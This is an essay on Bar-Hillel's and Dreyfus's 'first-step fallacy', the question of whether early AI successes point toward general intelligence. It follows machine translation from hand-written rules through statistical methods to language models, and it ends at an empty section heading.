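# The first-step fallacy: Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus on whether step-by-step AI progress leads to general intelligence

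## What is the first-step fallacy?

The first-step fallacy is the mistake of concluding from an early success that one is on a continuous path to the final goal. The phrase comes from a dispute over artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make computers do things for which people need intelligence. By the early 1960s, computers could prove theorems in elementary logic, play legal but poor chess, and look up English translations of Russian words. Some leading researchers expected machines to match the human mind within a decade or two. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Hubert Dreyfus replied that the early programs gave no good evidence for that expectation.

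Bar-Hillel was a logician and a pioneer of machine translation, the use of computers to translate text between languages. He came to think that his colleagues had solved the easy problems first and then mistaken them for most of the work. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) credited him with the phrase "fallacy of the successful first step" and also shortened it to the now used "first-step fallacy".

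The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus came to AI through his students. According to Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, he was teaching theories of knowledge and perception at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when his students told him that the computer had made such theories obsolete. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, hired him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to assess the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI. RAND released his paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), over both men's objections. Dreyfus drew on phenomenology, a philosophical tradition that starts from first-person experience and describes how people perceive the world and find their way around it.

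### The disputed inference

Set out in steps, the reasoning that the two men attacked runs like this:

1. A program does X.
2. X is part of intelligence.
3. So the program is a step towards general intelligence.
4. So more steps of the same kind will arrive there.

General intelligence here means the ability to handle roughly the range of intellectual tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. Narrow AI performs one task or a limited family of tasks. Definitions of general intelligence vary, including within this dispute. Simon spoke of the whole range of problems to which people have applied their minds. Dreyfus thought the researchers of his day had a narrower goal, competence in the "more objective and disembodied areas of human behavior", which would not require a machine to cross a busy street.

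The program STUDENT, which Daniel Bobrow finished at MIT in 1964, illustrates the four steps. It took algebra problems in a restricted form of English, cut each sentence at cue words such as "times" and "equals", treated the pieces as unknowns and tried to set up simultaneous equations. If the equations had no solution, it cut the sentences differently and tried again. STUDENT solved such problems, and schoolchildren need intelligence to solve them, so steps 1 and 2 seem sound. Bobrow described STUDENT as a first step towards communicating with computers in natural language, and he expected further work on the same theory to produce much more sophisticated systems.

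Dreyfus objected that STUDENT's success depended on a peculiarity of algebra problems. A correct reading has to yield soluble equations, so the program could reject wrong readings with almost no knowledge of what the words meant. Ordinary conversation has no such check. Bobrow himself reported that STUDENT would misread "times" in the phrase "the number of times I went to the movies" as multiplication, with "number of" and "I went to the movies" as the two quantities. If Dreyfus was right, STUDENT did not solve algebra problems by using a limited form of the understanding that lets a person follow a conversation.

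Step 3 is the weak point because the word "step" has two meanings. It can mean the first in a series of attempts, or it can mean progress toward a destination. STUDENT was certainly a step in the first sense. It was a step in the second sense only if programs of its kind can lead to general intelligence, which is the point in dispute. Dreyfus observed in 2012 that first-step thinking has the idea of a successful last step built into it.

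### The monkey and the hill

Dreyfus defined the first-step fallacy as the belief that work on computer intelligence has, from the start, been inching along a continuum with AI at its far end, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Mitchell (2021) quotes the definition in full in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon, a comparison others have repeated with slightly different wording. Mitchell refers to landing on the moon, while White (2019), in *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”*, refers to flight to the moon and cites a paper that Dreyfus published in 2007.

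Dreyfus made an earlier version of the comparison in the 1972 book, with a man climbing the tree. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of the influential anthology *Computers and Thought*, had defined progress in their field as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus answered that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress towards reaching the moon. The man has gained measurable height, but his method can't take him above the treetop.

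Dreyfus used the tree-climbing image to separate two explanations for slowing progress. The field might be on a continuum like that of velocity, where each further acceleration takes more energy as a body approaches the speed of light. Or it might have met a discontinuity, which can be crossed only with entirely different techniques. More money and bigger machines would still bring some progress on a continuum, though with diminishing returns, but they would not get the field across a discontinuity.

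In 2012 Dreyfus offered a milder comparison. He wrote that climbing a hill should not assure anyone that he will reach the sky by continuing, since he may have overlooked a serious problem ahead. This comparison is about what the climber is justified in believing. The monkey comparison also suggests that the goal is out of reach, because every reader already knows that climbing trees will never get anyone to the moon. Neither comparison can settle whether it fits AI, because each assumes that the route stops short of the goal without showing that it does.

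### What Simon and Minsky had predicted

The two critics were answering real forecasts by people at the head of the field. In 1957 Simon told an audience that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create". In a visible future, he went on, the range of problems that such machines could handle would be as wide as the range open to the human mind. Dreyfus opened his RAND paper with this speech and with the four predictions in it, for each of which Simon allowed ten years:

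- a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

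Simon had some grounds for confidence. The Logic Theorist, a program he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw, had proved 38 of 52 theorems taken from *Principia Mathematica*, a standard treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. The three were also developing the General Problem Solver, which compared the present state of a problem with the desired one and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. In 1958 they wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence" to reach the problem-solving power they had in mind. That claim is close to steps 3 and 4 of the inference.

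Simon relied on more than the programs' early success. He and Newell thought they had the beginnings of a theory of why the programs worked. In their view, people solve problems with heuristics (rules of thumb that often help and sometimes fail), and a computer can run the same rules. If that theory were true, it would be a reason to expect the early results to generalise. Dreyfus evidently saw this, since he spent the whole second part of his 1972 book arguing that the researchers had no good evidence for the assumptions behind their optimism. The charge of fallacy therefore depends on a further argument about how people think, because a researcher with a well-supported theory of intelligence could call a program a first step without committing a fallacy.

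The later forecasts were broader. Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Dreyfus and Brey date this to 1965, which puts the deadline in 1985; Mitchell dates it to 1960. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In November 1970, *Life* magazine quoted several computer scientists who expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to fifteen years, and a machine at genius level a few months later.

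Minsky knew that the programs of the 1960s were narrow. He had complained that each of the earlier ones worked only on its own speciality and that nobody could combine two of them. He wrote that the narrow range of the newer programs, including STUDENT, "does not indicate lack of progress toward generality", because they were steps towards ways of handling knowledge. Dreyfus called this a new version of the fallacy. Taken literally, Minsky's remark is correct, since a narrow program may contain a general idea. But it only removes an objection and doesn't supply the evidence that a forecast with a date needs.

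### From symbols to scaling

Nearly all the programs that Dreyfus examined belonged to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and manipulates them by rules that people write. Brey explains that such a program handles the symbol "dog" purely by its form, and what the word means to a person plays no direct part in the processing. Neural networks are a rival approach that is just as old. A neural network's behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted on examples, with no hand-written rules for the task. In an essay on the two schools, Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe symbolic AI as using logic and neural networks as using statistics.

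Most of the field has since adopted neural networks. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, usually with further training to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Scaling means improving such models by increasing their size, their training data and the computing power used to train or run them.

People continued to describe AI systems as first steps after the methods changed. Mitchell collected examples from three generations of machine. Commentators hailed Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as the first step of an AI revolution; IBM described Watson, its question-answering system, as a first step into a new era of computing; and GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was called a "step toward general intelligence". These systems have little in common technically, so an argument against one may not apply to the others, but the point about the word "step" applies to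 all three.

### Three claims to keep apart

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus are often cited together as if they had made a single objection. Their writings contain at least three, of very different strength:

- (a) Early success does not prove final success.
- (b) A specific obstacle lies ahead.
- (c) The goal cannot be reached by this method at all.

Claim (a) is about evidence. Someone who fully expects AI to succeed can accept it, and the arrival of general intelligence would not refute it, since a forecast can come true even if the reasons for it were bad. For the same reason, (a) is not a reason to predict failure. It is also a modest claim, because few researchers have spoken of proof, and it leaves open the harder question of how much evidence an early success provides short of proof.

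Anyone making claim (b) has to say what the obstacle is. The usual candidate is common sense, the everyday knowledge and judgement that people use without noticing. Mitchell reports that Dreyfus, like many others before and after him, saw it as the obstacle nobody had expected. Unlike (a), claim (b) would be wrong if machines got past the obstacle, though it would be partly right if they did so slowly and at great expense.

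Claim (c) is the boldest, and it depends on what "this method" covers. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that important advances in some kinds of intelligent activity would have to await computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing prototype. In the 1972 book he allowed that an artificial agent with a body, built from components sufficiently like human ones, could be intelligent. But he varied in which method he called hopeless. Sometimes he meant everything that runs on a digital computer, and sometimes only programs that follow heuristic rules. A neural network simulated on a digital computer is included in the first sense but not the second, as Dreyfus noted in passing.

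Dreyfus was more sceptical than Bar-Hillel. Bar-Hillel told a meeting of AI researchers that the step from not doing a thing at all to doing it a little is much smaller than the next step, to doing it well. His remark combines claim (a) with a warning about how much remains to be done. Dreyfus quoted it with approval but then called it "too generous", because it assumed that the first step was in the right direction. He argued that nobody may speak even of an easy first step without some reason to believe that further such steps would reach the goal, and that the steps so far "may well be strides in the opposite direction". The demand for a reason belongs with (a), and the suggestion about direction leans towards (c). Dreyfus made both points on the same page, and evidence for the first can easily seem to support the second.

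## Why did Bar-Hillel think early successes with language left the hard part untouched?

At a 1958 conference in Teddington, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, read a paper called "Programs with Common Sense". He proposed a program, the advice taker, that would store everyday facts as sentences of formal logic and deduce from them what to do. Bar-Hillel, who was there, said in *Discussion of the Paper* that the proposal belonged in the *Journal of Half-Baked Ideas*, a periodical that the statistician I. J. Good had recently suggested founding. Bar-Hillel's objections resemble the ones he published against machine translation two years later. In both fields, a person was supplying knowledge that the machine lacked, which made the machine's share of the work look larger than it was.

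### A trip to the airport

In McCarthy's example, a man is at his desk at home and wants to be at the airport. The program starts from premises such as at(I, desk) and at(desk, home), and from rules about walking and driving. After about two dozen steps, it should conclude do(go(desk, car, walking)), meaning that the man should walk from his desk to his car.

Bar-Hillel first objected to McCarthy's treatment of "at" as transitive, meaning that if A is at B and B is at C, then A is at C. Bar-Hillel took "at" to mean roughly "right next to", and the rule fails for that relation. If the desk is next to the door and the door is next to the stairs, the desk need not be next to the stairs, and applying the rule often enough would put everything next to everything else. McCarthy replied that he had not meant the English word. He used "at" as a label for the relation between a place and a smaller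 place within it, for which the rule holds. This answers the objection, but the misunderstanding is still instructive because Bar-Hillel had read into the symbol what any English speaker knows about "at", while the program would have had only the rule.

The example also left out time. Whether the man should walk to his car depends on when he has to be at the airport, how far away it is and how fast he can drive. A taxi might be cheaper, or he might cancel the flight. So the instruction to walk to the car does not follow from McCarthy's premises the way a theorem follows from axioms. Bar-Hillel estimated that a sound deduction would need to be more complex "by many orders of magnitude".

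Oliver Selfridge, who worked on machine pattern recognition, defended McCarthy. He said people constantly reach correct conclusions from false premises, so the test for the program was whether McCarthy could keep changing it until it worked, and logical consistency did not matter. Bar-Hillel answered that McCarthy had promised faultless deduction, which made this defence irrelevant. Selfridge then explained that he was defending McCarthy, not the programme. McCarthy agreed with Bar-Hillel that the logic was meant to be faultless, though nobody could guarantee the premises. Selfridge's looser test would have answered the complaint about validity, but not the next one.

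Bar-Hillel said the decisive question was how the machine would choose its premises. McCarthy had remarked that a machine with human competence at finding its way around would have almost all of them in its memory. Bar-Hillel replied that even if the machine somehow had countless millions of facts there, something would still have to pick out the few that matter for getting to the airport. McCarthy had put that subject off to another paper. Picking out, from everything one knows, the facts that bear on the case at hand is known as the relevance problem. In the airport example, McCarthy had solved it himself by choosing the premises the deduction needed.

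Bar-Hillel did not believe that any program could take an arbitrary problem and sort "all facts in the universe" into relevant and irrelevant ones. That standard is too high, since no person can do it either. He himself had said that many people sometimes fail to find the relevant premises of an argument. A program would match them if it found good enough premises most of the time, and nothing he said at Teddington shows that this is impossible. His claim that much work remained was stronger. He thought the relevance problem was orders of magnitude harder than writing rules of thumb for proofs in elementary logic, which Newell and Simon had done. McCarthy would have to do much more to persuade him that "even the first step in bridging this gap has already been taken". By the end of the discussion he had conceded only that a powerful programming language might have prepared the way for a first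 step, and he called it "a gross exaggeration" to claim that one was well on the way.

In his reply to Bar-Hillel, McCarthy agreed that a practical program would need a more complex model. But he held that the conceptual difficulties already arise in the simple example, and that a researcher who solves them there can easily add complexity. This is a weak answer to the relevance problem. A program that receives only the facts it needs never has to decide which facts are relevant, so the simple example leaves out the difficulty Bar-Hillel asked about.

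McCarthy had an answer to a related problem, which was how to avoid storing every fact the machine might need. He deliberately left the statement that one can drive from home to the airport out of the premises, because nobody remembers such a statement for every pair of places. A county with 100 known places has 4,950 pairs. The machine was to derive the statement from general rules when needed. This saves storage, but the machine still has to select which few of the statements it could derive are worth deriving.

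### What the translation programs had achieved

Bar-Hillel had watched machine translation grow quickly on its first results. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) recalled that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on it, and that spending that year was not much more than $10,000. He estimated that at the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and had spent about three million dollars that year. Many groups were aiming at fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT), meaning machine output as good as an average qualified translator's, with no human editing.

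An early success came from a machine dictionary, simulated by hand, that listed in columns the possible English equivalents of each word in a foreign sentence. A reader who knew the subject but not the language could usually pick a sensible sentence out of the columns. In *Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1953) printed what such a dictionary might produce for a German sentence about microscopes. The columns allowed some 50,000 combinations even without counting the prepositions, yet he expected most readers to end up close to the right translation.

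The dictionary gave 50,000 combinations, but a reader who understood the subject rejected nearly all of them. Anyone who judged the method by the final sentence would credit the machine with the reader's knowledge. In 1960 Bar-Hillel wrote that the problems solved in those years "were indeed many but just the simplest ones", and that the supposedly few remaining ones were very hard.

### The box in the pen

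To show what remained unsolved, Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, used the simple sentence "The box was in the pen." In his example, a boy called John has been looking for his toy box and finds it in the pen. Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a tool for writing and an enclosure where small children play. A translator has to decide which is meant, because hardly any other language will have one word for both. Any reader with enough English understands that it is the playpen without stopping to think, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

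Bar-Hillel thought that giving a program more of the text would not solve this problem. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, had argued that the meaning of an ambiguous word becomes clear if one can see enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel agreed that this is true for intelligent readers, for whom authors write, but called it a fallacy to assume the same of computers. The story about John doesn't mention any sizes. A reader works out which pen is meant from knowing that a toy box is too big for a writing pen and small enough for a playpen. A program that processed the whole paragraph, or even a whole book, would still lack that knowledge.

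He made the same point against the thesaurus method, which chooses a word's meaning by checking for related words nearby. In "The pen was in the inkstand", the word "inkstand" leads the method to the correct French translation, *plume*, a pen for writing. "The inkstand was in the pen" contains the same words but reverses which object has to fit inside the other, so the method wrongly gives *plume* again.

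An experiment Abraham Kaplan did for RAND had seemed to support Weaver. Kaplan found that, on average, two neighbouring words on each side reduce a word's ambiguity almost as much as context can. Bar-Hillel (1951), in *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*, had himself used this result to explain why a human editor can choose the right meaning so quickly. But the result does not show that a program without the editor's knowledge could use the same few words to choose the right meaning.

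Whenever Bar-Hillel presented the pen sentence, colleagues asked why not just give the machine the missing knowledge. A programmer could add a rule about boxes and pens, but the next sentence would require some other fact, and he dismissed such patches as arbitrary. A general solution would need "a universal encyclopedia" inside the machine, which he thought "utterly chimerical" because the facts people know are, in a sense, infinite in number. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than memorising them.

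Bar-Hillel's chair example shows that no list can hold everything a person knows, but this proves less than he wanted, because a program can infer facts that aren't on the list. If a programmer stored a rough size for each of 10,000 kinds of object, the machine could compare any two of them, which makes almost 50 million possible comparisons. Bar-Hillel granted that one could envisage a machine capable of the same inferences as a person, but objected that nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it perform them "in the same or similar circumstances" as a person would. To interpret the pen sentence, the machine has to select size, rather than weight, price or colour, as the basis for comparison. His argument about encyclopedias thus becomes the relevance problem he had put to McCarthy.

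His conclusion also depended on how often such sentences turn up in real texts. He admitted that he had no idea, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. He thought it enough that they sometimes occur, because an organisation that promised human quality would then still have to employ an editor. This argument is too quick, because qualified translators also make mistakes, as he acknowledged elsewhere in the survey, and his standard was the average translator. A machine that mistranslated one sentence in every third article might well meet that standard. To rule this out, Bar-Hillel needed to compare the error rates of machines and people, and he had no such figures.

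### Existing programs and imaginable ones

The phrase "existing or imaginable" combines two claims that need different evidence. Bar-Hillel had plenty of evidence about existing programs, having visited almost all the major research centres in the United States in the autumn of 1958. He offered to produce Russian sentences that no method of fully automatic translation a group might offer in the near future could translate correctly, and to take them from printed sources if anyone thought invented ones unfair. He predicted that the methods would produce gibberish or, worse, a meaningful but wrong translation. He could also identify exactly what the programs lacked.

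To rule out every imaginable program, Bar-Hillel would have had to show that no program could either contain a counterpart of what people know about sizes or manage without one. The infinity of facts does not show this, and the absence of a serious proposal in 1960 reflects only the state of research at the time. He was also inconsistent about how much he had shown. In the demonstration he put FAHQT out of the question "for the foreseeable future", but in the main text of the survey he claimed "an almost full-fledged demonstration" that it was unattainable altogether.

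The argument does support the narrower conclusion that human-quality translation needs some equivalent of knowledge about the world, and that in 1960 nobody knew how to provide it. A machine that handled such sentences reliably would refute the claim that no imaginable program could do so. It would refute the narrower conclusion only if it had no such equivalent.

### The 80% fallacy

Bar-Hillel thought that partial successes led people to underestimate the remaining gap, and he used arithmetic to explain how. In his example, a sentence from a Russian scientific article has twenty words. Seven or eight of them have a single English rendering and the rest have several, for an average of two per word. Because the choices multiply, the sentence has a few tens of thousands of possible renderings. If a program settles sixteen words and leaves four with three renderings each, 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81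 candidates remain, which Bar-Hillel rounded to eighty. Many people, he wrote, tend to believe that the main bulk of the work is then over.

The number of candidates is a misleading measure. Singling out one rendering among 30,000 takes about 15 bits, where a bit is the information in one answer that halves the number of equally likely candidates. Singling out one among 81 still takes more than six. The table shows the calculation, starting from 30,000 candidates. It includes the cases of five and six undecided words because Bar-Hillel estimated that no method of his day could get below five or six without seriously endangering the quality of the output.

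| Words still undecided, with three renderings each | Renderings left | Share of renderings eliminated | Bits still missing | Share of the information still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 729 | 97.6% | 9.5 | 64% |
| Five | 243 | 99.2% | 7.9 | 53% |
| Four | 81 | 99.7% | 6.3 | 43% |

With four words open, the program has eliminated over 99 per cent of the renderings but still lacks about 40 per cent of the information. The exact starting figure hardly matters, since with 50,000 renderings the missing share is 41 per cent. Real renderings are not equally likely, so these percentages are only a guide, but the reason for the gap is general. Settling a word with three renderings removes two thirds of the remaining candidates. Early decisions therefore remove thousands of candidates and the last four together remove only 80, but a correct translation requires all of these decisions.

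Bar-Hillel called this another case of the "80% fallacy", a term he took from a chapter by W. E. Bull, C. Africa and D. Teichroew. The fallacy is to expect that after 80 per cent of a job is done, the rest will take a quarter of the effort already spent. He thought the rest would take many times that effort, and that a few per cent would stay "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

The arithmetic does not prove this last claim, because bits measure how much is undecided, not how hard it is to decide. A person who knows the subject may settle the four words in seconds. The claim about effort rests on the pen argument. Programs can settle words using grammar and the neighbouring words, so those left over will tend to require knowledge of the world. This is plausible, but Bar-Hillel had no measurements of effort, and he introduced his estimate of five or six leftover words as a dogmatic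 statement.

Bar-Hillel had made a related point about vocabulary eight years earlier. He calculated that a machine with 10,000 well-chosen German words would recognise more than 90 per cent of the words in an average text. He rejected the hope that an intelligent editor could fill in the rest, because rare words are the hardest to predict and so carry the most information. By the usual formula, a word that occurs once in every twenty words carries about four bits, and one that occurs once in a million carries about twenty. A machine that recognised 90 per cent of a text could therefore still miss the words that mattered most.

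### Smooth but wrong

Some groups accepted that fully automatic high-quality translation was not coming soon and settled for what the trade called "95%" output, smooth text that might contain errors. A program can produce it by printing the most frequent translation of each ambiguous word, or by following rules that hold in about 95 per cent of cases. Bar-Hillel thought this was the wrong compromise, and even a dangerous one. If one sentence in twenty is wrong, a paper of 200 sentences contains ten wrong sentences. They read as smoothly as the rest, so the reader has few clues to where they are. He called the result low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise", and warned that it might lead someone to act on a mistake.

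A method that is nearly always right can make this worse. In chemistry papers, a given Russian word will almost always have the same English meaning, so a chemistry glossary will nearly always translate it correctly. When the word means something else, the glossary still gives the usual translation. The sentence makes sense, so even an editor has no reason to question it. Bar-Hillel pointed out that nobody had seriously tested the method, and he wanted such tests before anyone claimed that it produced high-quality translations.

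Bar-Hillel preferred to sacrifice smoothness. When the machine could not decide, he wanted it to print several renderings or an ungrammatical text. It should give a single clean sentence only when it would be about as reliable as a qualified translator's. If researchers could count word frequencies cheaply, the machine might give the figures to the editor, but Bar-Hillel did not want it to decide anything by itself "on purely frequential reasons".

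Rough machine translations also take longer to read. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, published in *The Times Literary Supplement*, Bar-Hillel (1962) compared this extra reading time with the time saved in translation. A good translator needs up to two hours for a page of Russian science, while a machine would need about a minute and cost about the same. If a hundred scientists each spend six minutes reading the human version or twelve reading the machine's, the machine version takes them ten extra hours in total to save the translator two. His assumption that reading time would only double was lenient, since one report had found that it quadrupled. But on his own figures, the machine version saves time overall if fewer than twenty people read the page, which may well be the case for a specialised paper.

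### Statistics and learning machines

Bar-Hillel was once more open to statistics and learning. In January 1952, in the paper that appeared in a journal volume dated 1951, he named two ways in which a machine might resolve ambiguities of meaning by itself. It could have the relative frequencies of all sequences of two words, three words and so on, or it could have a "learning" organ. He expected neither soon. German had more than a million words in use, and he thought the pairs alone would probably run into the billions, more than any linguist knew. The construction of a learning organ was "still in its rudimentary stage".

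In 1953 Bar-Hillel restated the alternatives in engineering terms. Accurate automatic translation would require storage for trillions of bits, programs that could greatly improve themselves by learning, or some combination of the two. In each case, the machine would have to come much closer to human versatility than he expected any machine to come in the reasonably near future.

In his 1960 pen demonstration, Bar-Hillel did not consider whether a program might learn the missing knowledge, for instance from a large body of other texts. He asked only whether somebody could supply it as an encyclopedia, and the most text he allowed the program was the book containing the sentence. Leaving out learning weakens his claim about imaginable programs, because in 1952 and 1953 he had already sketched what a learning program would need.

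By 1962 Bar-Hillel had become openly scornful. He wrote that speculation about learning and self-organising machines for translation was at best premature and at worst "the free flight of fantasy at its wildest recklessness", and it troubled him that otherwise serious scientists had fallen for it. He did not give an argument against learning in that text. "Premature" was a fair description of the proposals of 1962, and it does not rule out later success.

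Elsewhere in the article, Bar-Hillel went much further. He took the phrase "slow neutrons and protons", in which "slow" may or may not apply to the protons. An expert usually knows which from background knowledge, and Bar-Hillel asserted that no counterpart of this knowledge could conceivably be available to a computer. He therefore called complete automation "wholly utopian". By his own account, he stated this conclusion briefly and dogmatically.

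### Could people and machines share the work?

Bar-Hillel wanted machines and human editors to divide the work of translation if full automation was out of reach. He described a continuum of possible divisions. Computers were getting cheaper and people more expensive, so he expected constant pressure to give the machine more of the work, but he saw no good reason to think this could continue until no human work was left. He thought commercial translation centres that divided the work this way had a serious chance of opening within a few years.

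In 1959 Karen Spärck Jones, who worked at the Cambridge Language Research Unit in Britain, objected in *Note on the Inappropriateness of the Division Made by Bar-Hillel* that partial automation would run into serious theoretical difficulties too. Words with several meanings also cause trouble in a partly automatic system. She wrote that Bar-Hillel must either allow each word only a few meanings or disregard the problem, and that neither was satisfactory. She also doubted that the machine could take over human operations one at a time, adding each to the existing procedures. She thought each extension would more probably force a fundamental reorganisation of those procedures, which would again require high-level theory.

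Her first point overlooks the answer Bar-Hillel had been giving since 1952, that the machine should print the alternatives and the editor should choose. Her second point is more fundamental because it uses his own kind of argument against him. Anyone who expects a partly automatic system to grow task by task assumes that its present procedures can be extended into a fuller system. Spärck Jones questioned that assumption at every stage, whereas Bar-Hillel questioned it only for the final stage.

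Three years later, in 1962, Bar-Hillel admitted that no combination of machine and editor was economically feasible, and he thought none was likely to become so in the near future unless researchers gave the partnership much more thought. This fits her warning better than his forecast. He blamed costs, and colleagues who found full automation more exciting, but did not say that she had been right about theory.

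In *Some Reflections on the Present Outlook for High-Quality Machine Translation* (1971), Bar-Hillel withdrew part of his argument, conceding that he had used the term "high quality" in "a much too absolute sense". Quality depends on the user and the situation. A translation may satisfy one reader but not another, or satisfy the same reader only when they can ask questions about it. He now wanted researchers to test every program immediately on its intended users and let those users decide how much quality to trade for speed.

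This concession weakens the step from "such sentences occur sometimes" to "an editor is always necessary". If quality is relative to a purpose, an occasional mistranslation of "pen" may not matter. Bar-Hillel still thought that the ideal of general quality comparable to a good human translator's had led to "a dead end". He now added that to understand a text fully, a machine would also have to take into account who had produced it, for what audience, and what background knowledge they assumed readers had. No adequate theory of these matters existed, and he thought one was unlikely in the near future.

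### Where the phrase comes from

Dreyfus credited Bar-Hillel with the phrase behind "first-step fallacy", but the phrase is hard to trace to Bar-Hillel's own words. In the endnote to that credit, Dreyfus cites no text by him and only recommends Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock*, a popular book about the pace of change, as an excellent illustration of the fallacy.

Dreyfus did give a source for Bar-Hillel's talk to AI researchers: "Critique of June 1966 Meeting", in the newsletter of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery. In the passage Dreyfus quoted, Bar-Hillel complained of people who take a first step and then regard the remaining ones as "nothing more than an exercise in technical ability". He called this "fallacious thinking" and found it throughout AI. The passage contains the full idea and the words "first step", but not the name "first-step fallacy".

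According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), Bar-Hillel explained "the fallacy of the first step" at a symposium on cybernetics in October 1967. He gave the example of a computer that plays the first six or seven moves of a chess game well, and said one cannot conclude from this that it will play the rest well. He reportedly tested this later on a program at MIT, which played standard opening moves until he made an unusual tenth move, after which it blundered badly. The column retells these events more than fifty years later and cites no published text of the talk.

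No known text by Bar-Hillel contains the exact phrase. Dreyfus's quotation from the newsletter is good evidence that the argument was Bar-Hillel's, and the Teddington discussion shows that he was already making it in 1958.

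## Did later translation systems prove Bar-Hillel wrong?

Bar-Hillel's forecasts can now be checked against more than sixty years of results. In his 1962 article he wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. But in the same article he wrote that the field was unlikely to leave its impasse without "a radical change in the whole approach". This second claim is weaker because it makes success depend on a new approach instead of ruling it out.

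Machines now translate many texts as well as professionals do, so Bar-Hillel's "never" was wrong. He was also wrong about the early programs if today's systems developed from them, because the early successes would then have been steps towards the goal.

### Thirty years of rules

In 1964 the American agencies that funded much of the research on machine translation asked a committee of scientists to evaluate it. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported in 1966 that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Its members found human translators faster, cheaper and more accurate, and recommended spending on linguistics and on aids for translators instead. American funding for machine translation then largely ended. ALPAC compared existing systems with human translators, so its findings are good evidence about those systems but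 not strong evidence about others.

Five years later the US Air Force funded another assessment, Lehmann and Stachowitz's *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. The study drew on 20 consultants, and Bar-Hillel spoke at one of its conferences. Lehmann and Stachowitz concluded that computers were no longer the obstacle and that "the essential remaining problem is language". They thought quality translation was achievable in the near future, and all their research recommendations concerned linguistics. They forecast a continuous path, in which programmers would update their procedures as linguists described language better.

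Systran, the best-known translation system of the following decades, continued the work of the 1950s. Peter Toma built it after working on the translation project at Georgetown University. It looked words up in large dictionaries and applied hand-written grammar rules. The US Air Force used it to translate Russian from 1970, and the European Commission adopted it in 1976.

By the mid-1990s this approach had made little progress. Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, knew of no estimate that put machines' share of the world translation market above 5 per cent. Correcting the raw output usually cost too much. The exceptions were narrow fields with restricted language, such as the weather forecasts translated by Canada's METEO system, and readers who accepted poor translations because they were cheap or the only ones available. Some researchers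 had built programs that drew inferences from stored knowledge, but these worked only in toy domains. By then everyone in the field accepted that a system needed knowledge of the world, but nobody could write enough of it down.

Macklovitch mentioned statistical translation, which was then a few years old. He did not count it as the radical change Bar-Hillel had asked for, because its goal was still a machine that translates by itself, and he expected such machines to stay marginal for "many, many years". He was mistaken to judge it by its goal rather than its method, which had changed radically.

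### From rules to examples

Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, did without hand-written rules of grammar. They took the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, and had a program estimate from matched sentences how words in one language correspond to words in the other. To translate a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e that gives the highest value of

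P(e) × P(f | e)

The program estimates P(e), the probability of e as a piece of English, by counting short sequences of words. It estimates P(f | e), the probability of the French sentence f given the English sentence e, from the matched texts.

Bar-Hillel had named counts of word sequences as one of two routes in 1952. Statistical translation entirely replaced the older method, since a developer could discard the dictionary and the grammar and start from texts. His objection still applied to the new programs, which made every decision for the "purely frequential reasons" that he distrusted. A program that only counts words cannot compare the sizes of a box and a pen. It picks whichever meaning of "pen" was more common in similar contexts, so it is right only when that happens to be the correct meaning.

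From about 2014, researchers replaced the tables of counts with a single neural network that reads the whole source sentence and produces the translation word by word. Google began moving its online translator to such a network in 2016. The change partly extended the earlier method, since developers still trained the program on the same kind of matched sentences and adjusted it to make the human translations as probable as possible.

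The move to language models kept the network design but changed the training material. Nearly all language models use the transformer, which came out of translation research. Vaswani and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* and tested it on translation from English into German and French. But language models learn mostly from ordinary text, little of which is translated. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers the annual contest held by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). All but one of the outside entries that year used language models.

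Around 1990, therefore, translation systems stopped building on the programs Bar-Hillel had seen. Every later method has reused either the data or the machinery of the one before it. The early dictionary programs were not technical steps towards today's systems, and Bar-Hillel was right not to count them as steps. He was less perceptive about learning machines, the alternative, which he had dismissed as fantasy by 1962.

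### Sentences that only knowledge of the world resolves

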